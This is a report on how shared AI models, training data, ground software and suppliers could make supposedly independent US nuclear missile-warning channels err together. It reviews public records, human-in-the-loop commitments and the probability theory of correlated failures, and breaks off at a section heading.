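# Shared AI Models and Training Data as a Source of Correlated Errors in Nuclear Missile Warning

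## How missile warning uses several sources to check itself

Nuclear missile warning means detecting ballistic missile launches, judging whether the missiles threaten a country or its allies, and telling national leaders in time for them to act. The United States does this with infrared satellites, ground-based radars, computer centres, command posts and the people who staff them.

A missile warning system can make two kinds of error. A *false alarm* is a report of an attack when there is none. A *missed attack* is a real attack that the system fails to report or that somebody dismisses. Making a detector more sensitive reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, so tuning alone cannot protect one instrument against both. Warning systems therefore compare several *channels*, each of which is a complete path from observation to judgement. A satellite, the software that processes its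 data and the crew who read the result form one channel, and a radar with its own software and crew forms another. If two channels agree, a chance error in either is unlikely to explain what they report.

That inference holds only if the channels err independently. A *common-mode failure* occurs when one cause disables or misleads several channels at once. The cause can be a fault in a shared power supply or a wrong value in a shared database. Machine learning adds another possible cause, because two programs trained on the same examples may make the same mistake about the same event even when their sensors have nothing in common. No public study has measured how often the channels of a working warning system err together. The available evidence comes from past false alerts, experiments in other fields, and reasoning about what the channels share.

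Two public documents describe the American procedure in detail. The first is Hart and Goldwater (1980), *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, which told the Senate Armed Services Committee how the system worked and where it had gone wrong. The second is SI 534-16, a 111-page instruction issued in September 2011 by US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under the Freedom of Information Act in 2018, and Hayes (2026) examined it point by point for the institute in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*. Hayes cautions that a later order may have superseded the instruction and that newer computers and communications may have replaced much of the equipment in it, but he thinks the main design still holds.

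### One launch, from detection to the President

Infrared satellites should detect the heat from the motor of a land-based intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) shortly after launch. In 1980, the warning system then compared the missile's infrared signature, the pattern of heat from its motor, with signatures that satellites had recorded from earlier Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off similar signals. Hart and Goldwater described a continuing problem in balancing the need to miss nothing against the risk of overwhelming crews with irrelevant detections.

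Strategic Command's 2011 instruction splits missile warning into three roles. *Detection* means picking out a launch from a background of aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. *Discrimination* means using features such as location and direction of flight to work out whether the launch threatens anyone the United States protects. *Notification* means sending the result to the command centres. Operators can adjust how readily each role produces anomalous reports, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated", according to a line Hayes quotes.

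Radar then confirms the detection. In 1980 the radars of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System would have detected an ICBM several minutes into its roughly 30-minute flight, and another radar, in the northern United States, would have detected it near the end. For a submarine-launched missile, the satellites would again detect it first, followed within minutes of launch by Pave Paws, a radar built to detect such missiles. Hart and Goldwater wrote that this flight could be short, and shorter than an ICBM's, but gave no figure. They added that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the complete system might also be available for only a short period. Confirmation takes up part of that period, and until radar tracks the missile, the warning depends on the satellites' infrared sensors alone.

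The evidence goes to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command whose commander assesses attacks on North America for both governments. In 1980 any sign of a real threat, or even ambiguous data, set off a series of conference calls. Duty officers at four command posts first held a *missile display conference*, which lasted until the NORAD commander judged whether the data showed a threat. If he thought a threat possible, a *threat assessment conference* brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and took the first steps to protect the forces. A *missile attack conference* would have brought in the President.

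Conference counts from 1979 and 1980 show roughly how much this filter removed. In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 display conferences on routine matters and 78 on detections that might have meant a threat to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 and 69. Over the same eighteen months, four events reached a threat assessment conference, including the false alerts of November 1979 and June 1980. Nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference. By 2011 Strategic Command was using the names National Event Conference and National Threat Conference. Nobody has published comparable counts for recent years.

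Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that an American alert now requires detection by at least two different and independent sensor systems before it passes to the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. They rely on open sources and infer part of their account. It probably does not contradict the senators' account, in which a satellite detection alone could start a conference, because the conference was a way of checking a detection, and the two-system requirement applies to sending an alert up the chain of command.

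### Five kinds of redundancy

"Several independent sources" covers at least five different arrangements, and they are far from equally independent.

Warning sensors differ most fundamentally in the physical effects they detect. *Dual phenomenology* is the practice of confirming an attack by two such effects, usually the heat of a missile's motor and a radar echo from its body. Solar glare can resemble a rocket plume on an infrared sensor but gives a radar no solid object to track, while a dead satellite can produce a misleading radar echo but has no burning motor. The practice therefore guards against natural look-alikes and against faults that affect only one type of sensor. But a rule that requires two detections fails to raise the alarm whenever either sensor misses the missile. Coverage can also be incomplete. Under the 2011 instruction, a sensor system earned a green rating once it covered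 75 percent of the area from which a threat might come, so a green rating did not mean that both kinds of sensor covered every launch point.

Two satellites can also observe the same plume from different angles, which specialists call stereo coverage. The two lines of sight fix the missile's position in three dimensions. The second satellite also guards against the failure of the first and against effects that depend on the angle of view, such as a reflection of the sun. In 2011 Strategic Command required full stereo coverage of an area to rate the satellites' coverage for theatre warning as green. But because both satellites measure heat, both will report something on the ground that is hot and bright enough to resemble a launch. Their agreement therefore adds much less evidence than a radar track would.

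Parallel ground sites protect against losing a site to fire, flood, power cuts, broken hardware or attack. The 2011 instruction provides for two fixed sites that run at the same time, both able to release reports, with one designated as prime. They receive data from the same satellites. If they also run the same processing software, a flaw in it will give the same wrong answer at both. It is unclear from Hayes's account whether they did, though there is a good reason to run the same software at a backup site, since switching sites should not change what is reported. Similarly, reports travelled to the correlation centre over both a fast path and a slower, more survivable one, and software there deleted the second copy as a duplicate. This made delivery more certain but did not add a second judgement of the data.

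Separate command posts provide a partly independent check. In 1980 the satellites and Pave Paws radars sent their data directly to four posts: NORAD, the Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command centre and its alternate site. The other three posts could therefore evaluate a submarine-launched attack themselves and compare their results with NORAD's. The remaining sensors, including the main radars for ICBMs, reported only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. In an ICBM attack, the other posts would have received satellite data directly but radar evidence only through NORAD. Comparing results between posts guards against a fault in one post's computers or in the link from NORAD, and against one crew's misreading. It doesn't protect against errors in the sensor data, because all the posts rely on the same data.

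Human judgement is the hardest of the five to classify. Hart and Goldwater stressed that trained people evaluated the data at every step and that only they could direct action. People can notice that a pattern of launches makes no military sense or remember that a test was due that morning, which a program may not know. How independent they are depends on the information they can see. An analyst with access to the raw sensor data can contradict the software, but one who sees only the software's conclusion can do little more than judge whether it is plausible.

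Some human safeguards do not require a second person's judgment. In peacetime, the 2011 instruction required theatre warning crews to use "two action release", which meant an operator had to take two separate actions, such as pressing a button twice, before a missile report went out. Hayes points out that this is not the two-person rule. It catches accidental actions but not errors of judgment, because an operator who sincerely believes the report is correct will press twice. In a crisis, the site commander could reduce the requirement to a single action.

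### Fast warning and certain warning from the same satellites

The standard of proof depends on whom the warning is for. Strategic warning, which serves the President and the Canadian government among others, must be timely, accurate, continuous and "unambiguous" under the 2011 instruction. Space Operations Command (2022) kept that standard in a later directive to its space warning units, which suggests that the standard remained in use even if the instruction has since lapsed. Theatre warning serves forces in a region under threat from shorter-range missiles. Because those missiles arrive so soon, theatre commanders adopted what Strategic Command calls "assured" warning, in which crews report as fast as they can and accept more false reports, since a needless order to take cover does little harm compared with a missed missile.

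The two services had separate communications networks and, on paper, separate systems, but both depended on the same infrared satellites. One Mission Control Station, at Buckley in Colorado, combined the data and released theatre reports over one network and strategic reports over the other. Theatre warning also did some of its own processing at ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan, which received data directly from the satellites. Hayes concludes that a flaw in the shared satellites, their data or the ground equipment could affect both services at once.

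A theatre report and a strategic report of the same launch can appear independent even when both rely on one satellite's measurement. An officer who treated the first as support for the second would be counting the same evidence twice. The system's layout makes this error possible, but no public record shows that it has happened.

The sensors share an operator as well. According to Space Operations Command, Mission Delta 4, a Space Force unit headquartered at Buckley, operates both the infrared satellites and two types of ground-based radar, for strategic and theatre warning. The two channels still rely on different physics, but now that they share a command, they may also share habits and training.

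### The sensors and the ground system in October 2026

The 2011 instruction relied on two generations of infrared satellites, and only the newer is still in service. The older, the Defense Support Program, launched 23 satellites, starting in 1970. Albon (2026) reported on 1 October, in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, that the last two took part in an exercise in early September 2026 and then moved to a graveyard orbit.

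The main system that remains is the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS). It has six satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where they keep pace with the Earth's rotation, and several sensors in highly elliptical orbits, according to Sodders's *Space System Command Celebrates Five Year Anniversary*. The first satellite of the next generation, Next-Gen OPIR (for overhead persistent infrared), has been ready for launch since January 2026. The Vanguard USA's *Space Force moves six NSSL launches from Vulcan to SpaceX* (2026), relaying other outlets, reports that the Space Force has moved a next-generation warning satellite from the grounded Vulcan rocket to a Falcon Heavy. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) reports that a separate layer of satellites in low orbit is still being developed in batches. On the ground, the Space Force accepted a new solid-state radar, the Long Range Discrimination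 Radar, for operations in December 2025, according to U.S. Space Force's *Combat Forces Command*.

All the satellites on this list, flying or planned, detect heat. Adding more improves coverage and makes the network more likely to survive an attack, but radar is still needed to check for missiles by a different physical method. Until September, the infrared satellites also included two separately designed generations of sensor, which might not have shared every weakness, but infrared detection now depends mainly on one generation.

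The ground side is converging faster. FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution) processes the satellites' data, and the warning squadron at Buckley accepted its data-processing software for operations on 23 September 2025. According to Space Systems Command, the Space Force's acquisition arm, FORGE handles SBIRS data from both kinds of orbit and took in Defense Support Program data for as long as those satellites supplied any. A program official quoted in Breaking Defense's *Space Force FORGEing ahead with missile warning ground system* (2025) expected FORGE's command-and-control part in 2028, when FORGE is to replace the older SBIRS ground system entirely and become the baseline for all missile warning and tracking. Space Systems Command says a transportable ground station, which the Space Force accepted in April 2025, provides a fallback and can process SBIRS data by itself.

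One company, SciTec, has a large part in FORGE. SpaceWar reports that the Space Force chose it in August 2022, after a twelve-month prototype competition, to write the missile-warning processing applications, and added sensor-specific applications to its work in March 2023. The government runs a separate competition for each piece to avoid buying everything from a single vendor, but SciTec won both pieces. In October 2026, SciTec's parent company, Firefly Aerospace, announced in *Firefly's SciTec Achieves Operational Milestone for U.S. Space Force FORGE System* that FORGE now also takes data from an infrared satellite called Wide Field of View.

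Even with stereo coverage, two satellites that observe a plume from different angles through different optics may send their data to software from one supplier. It is not publicly known whether their processing shares code or only a contractor.

### Training data, base models and signature libraries

In the same announcement, SciTec's president says the company uses AI and machine learning to process the satellites' data. This is a vendor's claim, and it doesn't establish which decisions, if any, the machine-learning software makes.

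A machine-learning model derives its rules from examples, called *training data*, whereas conventional software follows rules written by a programmer. A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into categories, so its training examples are labeled by category. One infrared track might be labeled as a certain type of missile and another as a forest fire. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The model can then label new inputs. It tends to do well on inputs that resemble its examples, but it may do badly on unfamiliar ones without any indication that its answer is unreliable.

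For missile warning, the examples come from a *signature library*, a store of recorded or simulated infrared and radar patterns. Software compares detections with these patterns, or engineers use them to train a classifier. The 1980 comparison with earlier Soviet launches already depended on such a store. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so a library has to rely on test launches, missiles fired in conventional wars, and simulation.

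Training a model from scratch is expensive, so developers often start from a *base model*, a large model already trained on broad data. They then adapt it to a particular job with a much smaller round of training, called *fine-tuning*. If two teams fine-tune the same base model, both products may inherit its errors, even if they do quite different tasks.

Dual phenomenology is vulnerable to errors in shared training data, a risk its designers had little reason to consider. Suppose that analysts misjudge how a new missile behaves, and engineers use the mistaken description to simulate both its plume and its radar echo. They train an infrared classifier on the simulated plumes and a radar classifier on the simulated echoes. When the real missile flies, neither its heat nor its echo fits the patterns the classifiers learned, and both may label it harmless. The system would then miss the attack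 even though both sensors, which rely on different physical principles, worked perfectly. No public evidence shows that American warning software has such a dependency.

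## What public documents say about AI in missile warning

Shared training data can cause joint errors only where the warning system uses machine learning, so it matters how widely the system uses it and for which tasks. The public record is patchy. A few companies and officials describe tools that already work, and many more describe tools that the Pentagon wants or is funding. The only other evidence comes from outside analysts, who infer from official priorities what classified systems probably contain. The tools variously support strategic warning, theatre warning, and missile defence, which directs interceptors against incoming missiles and can use the same sensors.

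### Tools reported in use

SciTec's claim that it uses AI and machine learning to process the infrared satellites' data is still the one closest to the warning system itself. The company writes software for FORGE, so a learned component there could affect both strategic and theatre reports. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* describes a similar role, in which AI goes through satellite data in seconds, picks out changes that could indicate a threat, and helps operators separate routine activity from anything urgent. Lockheed Martin also has a commercial interest in its claims, and it does not say whether a trained model or a fixed rule classifies a patch of heat as a missile.

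Ordinary automation in missile warning can be mistaken for machine learning. Saltini and colleagues list automated threat-assessment algorithms in Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment, the American system that combines raw sensor feeds and characterises a possible attack. But automation of this kind is much older than today's AI. *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists by Hays (2026; not Hayes of the Nautilus Institute), points out that the first early-warning radars already filtered cluttered echoes automatically, and that by the 1970s the Defense Support Program used automated recognition of infrared signatures. The difference matters for joint errors because an engineer can read a hand-written rule and compare it with the rule in another channel, whereas two trained models can share a flaw that does not appear in any written rule.

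A different sort of tool tries to predict launches. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical magazine article, describes Rhombus Power, a company that won a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions and reportedly tracks North Korean missile launches for an unnamed government client. According to the article, one of the company's products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000, or 78 percent, were accurate. That figure means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. The tool uses intelligence rather than data from warning sensors, so it is not a warning channel like a radar or a satellite. However, a forecast that a launch is likely could make a crew more willing to believe an ambiguous detection an hour later.

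### Tools sought or under development

The Space Force published its general plan for AI in March 2026. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* sets out three tiers. *Enterprise AI* consists of general-purpose tools open to the whole department, which Bartley Stewart, the command's data and AI officer, compares to the word processor and spreadsheet that come with a computer. This tier already exists. *Space Force Adopts AI Framework to Strengthen Decision-Making* (Edwards, 2026) mentions GenAI.mil, a platform that gives the department access to commercial models. *Functional AI* serves one profession, such as acquisition or testing, and is often an enterprise model trained further on specialised documents. *Mission-specific AI* is software built to solve one problem for one unit.

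Missile warning appears in the last tier. Space Systems Command says examples "could include" an application that helps a missile warning unit determine instantly what type of missile it is tracking. Such a classification tool could serve either strategic or theatre warning. The command does not say that anybody has ordered or fielded one. Edwards omits the "could" and lists systems that help warning operators identify threats, which makes the tool sound closer to service than it may be.

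The command also acknowledges that a few large companies develop most base models, each of which costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The first two tiers therefore rely on a few models by design. The third may not, because engineers could train a small model from scratch to classify infrared tracks, and that might well be the better choice for such a narrow signal.

Kane's *Facilitating Intelligent Conversations About Artificial Intelligence* describes a June 2024 forum where officials were still asking industry how AI could make better use of satellite data for missile warning and tracking. Projects on tracking dim targets were already under way. This detection and tracking work is useful because some newer missiles give off less heat than the ones the older satellites were built to find.

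The most detailed public request came in September 2026 from the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) describes the unit's solicitation for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The software would combine live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Its output would include alerts with confidence scores, displays for operators, and direct links that let other machines start command-and-control actions. The unit wants the alerts to support work with an analyst in the loop, work with a human "on the loop" who supervises and can intervene, and automated work.

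The engine would combine fusion, classification, alerting and display. Peck presents it as an aid to missile defence, though the solicitation also covers space threats and does not rule out a use in warning. Contractors must show that their product detects, characterises and attributes events faster and more accurately than existing systems. None of the performance requirements Peck lists concerns whether the fused sources might be wrong at the same time. The engine would receive bursts of up to five gigabytes, but its steady data rate of 20 to 30 megabytes a minute is roughly that of one compressed video stream. It would therefore probably receive mostly reports processed by other software, along with any mistakes that software made. Proposals were due on 24 September, so any contract is very recent.

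Golden Dome, the planned national missile shield, is the largest program in which AI might act on warning data. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the shield's command and control. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that the Pentagon had formed a command-and-control consortium by April 2026, and that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the program's open model was meant to bring in AI. Major General Mark Piper, a deputy director of operations at NORAD, called for an automated network that could detect threats and respond in milliseconds. Piper was talking about defence, but NORAD also assesses whether an attack on North America is real.

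It is much less clear who will supply the decision software. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who support the program, say in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that contract awards so far have bought interceptors, satellite bodies and launches, but not the rules that connect a sensor to an interceptor. Several firms are preparing anyway. Peck reports that Northrop Grumman announced a missile defence partnership with the AI firm Camgian in July 2026, and that BAE Systems has formed one with Scale AI.

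Strategic Command's public statements are broader and less detailed. In his March 2025 posture statement, the commander's annual written testimony to Congress, General Anthony Cotton wrote that the command "will use" AI and machine learning to enable and accelerate human decisions. Saltini and colleagues note that this was the first posture statement with a section on AI in nuclear command and control, and that Cotton called AI "central" to modernising it, for processing data, sharing information with allies and supporting decisions. These passages are all in the future tense. Hays wrote that, as of January 2026, the United States had made no explicit policy decision to put AI into the critical decision points of nuclear command.

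### What analysts infer

Analysts often go further than the officials they cite. Saltini and colleagues write that "we can assume" strategic warning will use AI-driven fusion to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. They openly infer this from Strategic Command's priorities, hints in official documents and the work of research centres. Some of their evidence is only loosely connected to their conclusions. They consider it highly likely that integration has begun, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with the nuclear weapons laboratories, but a research partnership with a laboratory does not show that warning centres use AI software. They also expect AI in the next version of a Navy data link by BAE Systems, though they note that the company's description of the link does not explicitly mention AI.

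Claims can also grow stronger as one author cites another. Hays writes that the military is already exploring AI to help distinguish real threats from space debris or reflections of the sun, and cites Kane's account of the 2024 forum. Kane mentions neither debris nor reflections. The claim may still be true, since these are obvious uses to explore, but the evidence offered is a question to industry and a project on dim targets.

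I would be surprised if classified programs contained no machine learning at all.

### The case for using AI

Officials have good reasons to want these tools. According to Space Systems Command, Stewart argues that AI can shorten decision time, reduce the decision-maker's mental load, and increase the certainty of the data behind the decision.

The Air & Space Forces Association's *Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats* (2025) transcribes a panel of officers. The Space Development Agency planned a tracking layer of 54 satellites, and its chief capability officer, Colonel Alexander Rasmussen, worried about whether people could make sense of more data than they had ever had to handle. Colonel Ernest Schmitt, then commander of Mission Delta 4, said that opponents were firing older missiles in larger numbers and timing them differently, and that hypersonic weapons posed a separate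 problem. A crew that has to sort hundreds of tracks by hand may miss an important one.

Faster software could also give people more time to think. If it matches a radar track to an infrared detection a few minutes sooner, those minutes can go to the conference calls. Hays argues that well-designed AI could make warning data clearer and so leave time for longer conferences among more decision makers. This answers the common worry that faster software would hurry the President, at least if commanders spend the saved minutes checking the warning.

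More accurate warning channels can be worth some loss of independence. If two fully independent channels each mistake one in 20 confusing events for an attack, both will be wrong about the same event once in 400. If AI reduced each channel's error rate to one in 1,000, joint false alarms would be rarer even if the two channels always made their mistakes together. This argument depends entirely on the error rates for rare and unfamiliar events, which the official documents do not give.

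### Where one model, supplier or data store could serve several channels

On the same panel, Colonel Robert Davis, who managed the purchase of warning satellites, said that the low-orbit and medium-orbit satellite systems were "mostly independent" by design. Messages from both go to three fusion engines on the ground, including the Space Force's FORGE. The two systems therefore share ground software, but no one has said that they share an AI model. Having three engines might also provide some diversity if different teams built them from different data, but AFA's transcript does not show whether they did.

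Missile warning and missile defence also share a supplier. Space Systems Command's *Space Force accelerates Missile Warning capabilities* announces a contract with BAE Systems for the command-and-control part of FORGE. This part is to work with both the current and the next generation of infrared satellites and, according to SpaceWar, will include commercial and open-source software. BAE is also working with Scale AI on missile defence. An auditor checking whether warning and defence shared a model would therefore have reason to start with BAE, although the company could keep the two products apart, with different teams and code.

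Even rival companies could train their models on the same data. The Space Force runs an AI TAP Lab that adapts commercial AI to military use, and Autonomy Global's *Humans and Machines, A Match Made In and For the Heavens* reports that this work starts with training systems on synthetic data. The lab's stated purpose is to support battle management, not missile warning. But if developers of infrared and radar classifiers used the same synthetic data set, a wrong assumption in the simulation that produced it would affect both classifiers.

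Shared AI models could also cause correlated errors in a less obvious way, through the software engineers who use them. Stewart suggests using AI as a "tool and die" shop, where it helps develop an algorithm instead of doing the job itself. Two teams could then write programs for different sensors that contain no AI but share the same mistake, because the same coding model suggested it to both. A list of the AI systems running in a warning centre would not reveal this shared source of error.

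Golden Dome could add a link between missile warning and missile defence. El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028* reports that Guetlein told senators the fastest way to a credible shield was to upgrade and connect systems the military already runs. Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM's JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome* quotes Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the task force preparing the shield for operations, on the idea of "any sensor, best shooter". If the same command software judged tracks for both interceptors and warning crews, an interceptor launch would look like independent confirmation of an attack, even though it came from the same judgement as the warning. Gopalaswamy and Dant warn that decision software from a single provider would be a single point of failure. They want open interfaces and an integrator with no tie to a vendor. Open interfaces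 would make a faulty model easier to replace, but they would not prevent several suppliers from starting with the same model.

| Possible shared element | What it could connect | What is publicly established |
|---|---|---|
| FORGE processing | Infrared satellites of different types; strategic and theatre reports | Shared ground software; the role of machine learning is unknown |
| BAE Systems | The warning ground system and AI for missile defence | One company works on both; no shared model is known |
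| Enterprise base models | Analysts at separate posts; tools for separate units | Department-wide access; no use in warning is known |
| Synthetic training data | Infrared and radar classifiers | A Space Force lab uses such data; no link to warning is known |
| AI coding tools | Conventional software in any channel | An official recommends the approach; no warning case is known |
| The Defense Innovation Unit's engine | Radar, imagery and intelligence reports | A request for proposals |
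| Golden Dome command software | Warning sensors and interceptors | Under development |
| Data sets shared with allies | American and allied assessments | An aim of Strategic Command, as Saltini and colleagues report it |

None of these sources shows one AI model, or one training set, at work in two American warning channels.

### What a human in the loop guarantees

Officials usually respond to worries about AI and nuclear weapons by saying that a person will stay in control. That answer rests on several commitments that cover different things.

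Of three official statements on AI and nuclear weapons, Strategic Command's is the broadest. Its 2025 posture statement, which Hays quotes, promises that a person will take part in every step critical to "informing and executing" a President's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. On a natural reading, "informing" includes warning. Congress took a narrower position in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which states a policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. The section names three concerns: how weapons systems function, how forces validate communications from command authorities, and the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a presidential decision. These cover weapons and orders, but not the evidence that an attack is under way. The narrowest statement is the understanding that Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima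 in November 2024, which affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is a political statement and creates no rule for warning software.

Missile defence has a looser standard. Guetlein said in September 2026 that control of Golden Dome could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and would move towards more automation as the threat accelerated. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who would decide that the threat had accelerated. If a warning system made that decision, an error in the system could also reduce the human checks on the defence.

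Even the broadest commitment requires only that a person take part, without specifying what that person must be able to see. For example, an infrared crew might approve a report because a classifier labelled the track a missile, and a radar crew might approve another because a second classifier, trained on the same faulty simulation, labelled the echo a missile. The NORAD commander would receive two reports approved by people and could judge that the attack is real. People would have acted at every step and every commitment would have been kept, even though both reports contained the same error. If both classifiers instead dismissed a real attack, there might be no report for anyone to approve.

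To protect the independence of sensors, a commitment would have to cover the evidence as well as the decision. Hays comes close to such a commitment when he writes that fusion software must preserve "corroborated indications from independent sensors" while it filters out false alarms. Under such a commitment, a commander could still see what the radar alone had reported, and could find out whether the software that processed the radar data had anything in common with the software that processed the infrared data.

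## The probability theory of channels that fail together

A radar report that confirms an infrared detection is strong evidence only if the two channels rarely give the same false report. Probability theory can quantify that evidence, given how often each channel errs and how often they err together. Neither figure is public for missile warning, so the error rates and odds in the worked examples below are illustrative.

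### Conditional independence and the joint error rate

Two good channels agree most of the time because both respond to what is really happening. They stay silent on a quiet day, and both would report a real attack. That sort of agreement is harmless. The trouble starts when both give the same wrong answer, so a useful definition of independence has to hold the truth fixed. Two channels have *conditional independence* if, given what is really happening, an error in one gives no information about whether the other errs. For false alarms, this means

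P(both report an attack | no attack) = P(A reports an attack | no attack) × P(B reports an attack | no attack)

where the vertical bar means "given". There is a separate condition for missed attacks, and a pair of channels can meet one condition without the other. Two classifiers that learned from the same faulty simulation might produce unrelated false alarms and still overlook the same missile.

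*Error correlation*, written r, measures how far the channels' errors depart from independence. It is 0 when the channels err on the same events exactly as often as they would by chance, 1 when they always err on the same events, and negative when they do so less often than chance. An "event" is anything both channels have to classify, such as a flare of sunlight or a test launch.

The joint false-alarm rate follows from the definition of correlation. Score each channel 1 when it gives a false alarm and 0 when it does not, and suppose that both have the same false-alarm rate, p. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both channels err, so its average is the joint rate. The covariance of the scores is this joint rate minus p². Dividing the covariance by the variance of a single score, which is p(1 − p), gives r. Rearranging,

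joint false-alarm rate = p² + r·p(1 − p)

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives the general formula for two programs with different failure rates. The probability that both fail on the same input is the product of the two rates plus the covariance of their failures.

Suppose each of two channels gives a false alarm on one harmless event in 1,000, so that p = 0.001. If the channels are independent, both give a false alarm on the same event one time in a million. With a correlation of r = 0.01, the rate rises to about 11 in a million. A system that classified 10,000 harmless events a year would produce a joint false alarm about every nine years instead of once a century.

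A correlation of 0.01 would take a very large number of test events to detect. When one channel gives a false alarm, the chance that the other does too rises from 0.1% to 1.1%, so in almost 99 cases out of 100 the second channel still gives no alarm. The effect on the joint rate is still large because p², the joint rate under independence, is so small. The joint rate doubles once r is about as big as p.

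### What two agreeing alarms are worth

A commander wants to know the probability of an attack given the alarms, which differs from the probability of the alarms given no attack. Bayes' rule connects the two. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds of an attack before the alarms by the *likelihood ratio* to get the odds after them. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the alarms are if there is an attack than if there is not.

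Suppose the prior odds that a given event is an attack are one in a million, and that each channel detects 99% of real attacks and has a false alarm probability of 0.001. One alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.001, or 990. That raises the odds of attack to about one in 1,000, so a single alarm is almost certainly false. Two independent alarms have a ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.000001, or about 980,000, which makes the probability of attack just under 50%. If the channels' false alarms have a correlation of r = 0.01, the ratio drops to about 89,000 and the probability to about 8%.

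| Error correlation r | Joint false alarms per million harmless events | Probability of attack after two alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 49% |
| 0.001 | 2 | 33% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 8% |
| 0.1 | 101 | 1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

An officer who assumed independence when r was 0.01 would therefore overestimate the probability of an attack by a factor of about six. At r = 1, the second alarm provides no additional evidence of an attack.

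The effect of correlation also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarms. If a crisis had already raised that probability to one in 1,000, two alarms would imply a 99.9% probability of attack under independence and still about 99% at r = 0.01. A small correlation changes the conclusion most when an attack is very unlikely to begin with, as it is on most days.

### Why separately built channels still err together

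Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that having separate teams build the channels without talking to each other is not enough to keep r at zero. They studied the kind of software used in flight control, where several programs perform the same calculation and a majority vote picks the answer.

Their argument rests on the idea that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the programs that developers might write for a task that would fail on input x. Two teams working separately amount to two random draws from those possible programs. On any particular input, the draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)². But nobody knows in advance which input will come next. Averaging over all of them gives

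joint failure rate = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance cannot be negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In any realistic task, the failures of separately developed programs are therefore positively correlated. When one program fails on an input, that is evidence that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail on it too.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two identical coins. Each lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25, even though neither coin influences the other.

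The difference is small there because 0.4 and 0.6 are close together. False-alarm rates could vary much more between events. Suppose that 0.1% of harmless events are of a confusing kind that sets off each channel 90% of the time, while every other harmless event does so only 0.01% of the time. The average false-alarm rate is still almost exactly 0.001, as before. The joint rate is 0.001 × 0.9², or about 0.0008, plus a negligible contribution from the ordinary events. This is about 800 times the rate under independence and corresponds to r of about 0.81. With the same prior odds and detection rate, two agreeing alarms now imply only about a 0.1% chance of attack, hardly more than one alarm did. A harmless event that has set off the first channel is 90% likely to be of the confusing kind, so it will probably set off the second channel as well.

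Low error rates do not prevent programs from failing together. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a program fails on average twice in 10,000 inputs, and no input causes more than 10% of possible programs to fail. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would reduce the failure rate by more than five orders of magnitude, but in their model the reduction is about two. Getting below one failure in a billion takes 17 programs in their model, compared with five under independence.

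Adding channels can even make errors more likely. If more than half of all possible programs fail on an input, a majority vote among more channels is more likely to get that input wrong. In the warning example, a confusing event sets off a single channel 90% of the time, but it sets off at least two of three channels 97% of the time. Requiring all three to agree would lower this to 73%, but the system would miss more attacks.

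Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient, r, could capture all of this. If the error rates of two channels are known, r determines their joint error rate, but with three channels the same pairwise correlations are compatible with different rates of all three failing at once. The coefficient also depends on the mix of events as well as on the channels. If confusing events became ten times as common, both the error rates and the joint rate would rise sharply, even if the software stayed the same. A correlation measured in peacetime may therefore be a poor estimate of the correlation in a crisis, when an opponent may be jamming radars or moving missiles.

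Hardware behaves in a similar way. *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) describes a 1987 model by Hughes in which operating conditions correspond to hard inputs. If one of two identical emergency pumps fails to start, the conditions are probably stressful for that type of pump, so the other is more likely to fail too. In the extreme case, each set of conditions stops either both pumps or neither, and the second pump adds no protection.

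Eckhardt and Lee's result describes separate teams, and machine-learning channels that share an ancestor may do worse. Two classifiers that come from the same base model are not independent draws, even on a single event. Their joint error rate would be the squared mean plus the variance of difficulty plus a third term, the average extra tendency to fail together on events of equal difficulty. Shared training data can also change the difficulty itself, since an event missing from the data may become hard for every model trained on that data. Experiments are needed to measure the size of these effects.

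### Using different methods on purpose

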